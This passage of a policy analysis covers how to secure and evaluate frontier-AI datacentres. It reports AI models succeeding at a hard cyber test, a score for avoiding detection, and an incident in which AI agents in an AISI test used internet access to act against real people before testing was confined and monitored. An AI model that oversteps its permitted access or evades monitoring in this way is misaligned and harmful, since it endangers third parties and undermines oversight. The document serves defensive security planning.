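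Zero Energy had been checked as a careful company might check its own systems. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that its designers had modelled the likely threats and reviewed the security design, and that nobody had planted a vulnerability. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI put the median cost at $168.

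The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no defenders responded, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found limits. GPT-6 Astra solved all of the individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. It scored 52% for avoiding detection, barely above Sol's 51%, which suggests that monitoring is still worthwhile. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

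OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.

Certification bodies may have to revise their attack scores as AI makes attacks easier. Under Common Criteria, an attack that takes an expert two months gets 7 points for time and 6 for expertise. If an AI model lets a beginner carry it out within a day, both scores fall to zero. If this was the easiest known attack on a product and scored 25 in total, its score would drop to 12 and its rating would fall from Beyond High to Enhanced-Basic, even though the product hadn't changed. Evaluators might add some points back if few attackers could obtain the model. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, says in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*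 (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

Evaluators can now use AI models to run penetration tests on every update. At $168 a run, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, though attacks on GPU firmware could cost much more than attacks on a company network. The evaluator learns something important for little money if a model breaks in, but a failed attempt rules out only attacks that model can carry out, and an intelligence service may have better tools.

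Human experts are still necessary for that reason. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states. To compensate, they would give testers insider passwords, full design documents and access that simulates an unknown flaw. Their example deadline for urgent fixes is two weeks, twice as long as the SL5 benchmark allows for critical updates.

AI testers need confinement as well. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of those tests. An agent that broke into a real enclave could reach the weights, so the update procedure uses a copy with dummy weights.

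### Who should evaluate

No single evaluator has everything the process needs. The ratings in this table are inferences from the earlier cases.

| Evaluator | Access | Clearance | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency, such as the NSA | Needs the companies' consent or a new law | Full | Independent of the company, but may want to keep flaws secret for its own spying | Excellent experts with many other duties |
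| Licensed laboratory | By contract, including source code | Varies | Weakened because the maker pays | Enough for small parts; little experience with AI clusters |
| Resident assessors | Daily, to staff, systems and logs | Feasible for a small team | Good at first, but they may grow close to the staff | A few people per site |
| Operator | Complete for its own systems; limited for the chip maker's | Mostly private background checks | None | The most people, able to act within hours |

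The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the model for resident assessors, keeps at least two inspectors full time at each operating reactor site. Gekker and colleagues suggest this kind of continuous assessment for AI companies. They would rotate assessors, keep auditing separate from paid advice, and let the government make spot checks. They also argue that trade secrets should not limit what assessors examine in high-risk systems. Three of the authors work for Irregular, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the company's market.

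To assess security against attacks by states, Banerjee and Aarne want teams from the US intelligence agencies to test AI infrastructure while private companies try to poison the models. This division is sensible because the agencies know more about espionage and the companies know more about machine learning.

The four evaluators could share the work. A licensed laboratory would evaluate the core once for each generation of chips. The operator would run the checks on each update, and a resident assessor would provide the outside signature. Government teams would attack the whole site from time to time. Assessors of the driver would do better to work at NVIDIA than at each data centre, since one comparison of the source code could serve every customer.

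### Nevo's national programme

RAND's Nevo has proposed a US government effort that would supply much of this. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate it over two to three years. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run a formal-verification programme for frontier AI to develop methods that companies could use without specialists. Other agencies would maintain sites for testing AI hardware and share tamper-resistance technology that the government has sometimes kept to itself.

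In quarterly exercises, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. These exercises would come closest to a real SL5 attack. Because NVIDIA would release one or two new Linux drivers between exercises, the update procedure would deal with each new driver, while the exercises could test the site's design and staff.

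Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. These are the right places to try the split between a proved core and confined software, because their software can stay the same for longer and the objection about training does not apply. A full-scale site would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it and operate it through a partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

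Government ownership would settle who accepts the risk, but it would make the assessment less independent, because the same government would own the site, set its requirements and test it, much as it did with X-ARBITOR. The proposal also leaves open who would approve each software update. A resident assessor who reports to neither the company nor the agency running the site could do this.

### What to settle before the chip design

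Nevo wants the country to develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. That works for software, but an accelerator either has the necessary circuits or it does not. Before the design goes to the factory, the buyer, the maker and the evaluator would therefore have to agree on at least these points:

- **The core.** Which circuits and firmware enforce secrecy, what they must guarantee, and how they connect to the parts that will change.
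- **Control of memory.** The accelerator, not the host, decides who can read decrypted weights.
- **Keys.** Who creates, holds and replaces them. Gekker and colleagues note that current protected modes leave this to the hardware vendor by default.
- **Signatures.** How to replace the algorithm that checks firmware if somebody breaks it.
- **Attestation.** Which firmware and settings each report covers, and how machines keep proving their identity during an update.
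- **Tampering.** Which physical attacks the chip must resist. FIPS 140-3 does not explicitly cover attacks by states.
- **Evidence.** Which source code, circuit designs and proofs the evaluator will receive, and when.

The first and last points come from experience with certification, since a formal model is hard to add to a finished product. The others mostly follow the published proposals.

Time is especially short for the physical protection. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years. Work that began in December 2026 would finish between June 2028 and December 2030, while the SL5 Task Force wants the whole system to be possible by 2028 or 2029. If development took closer to four years, the first accelerators for SL5 sites would have to rely on guards and locked rooms for protection that the chips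 could not yet provide.
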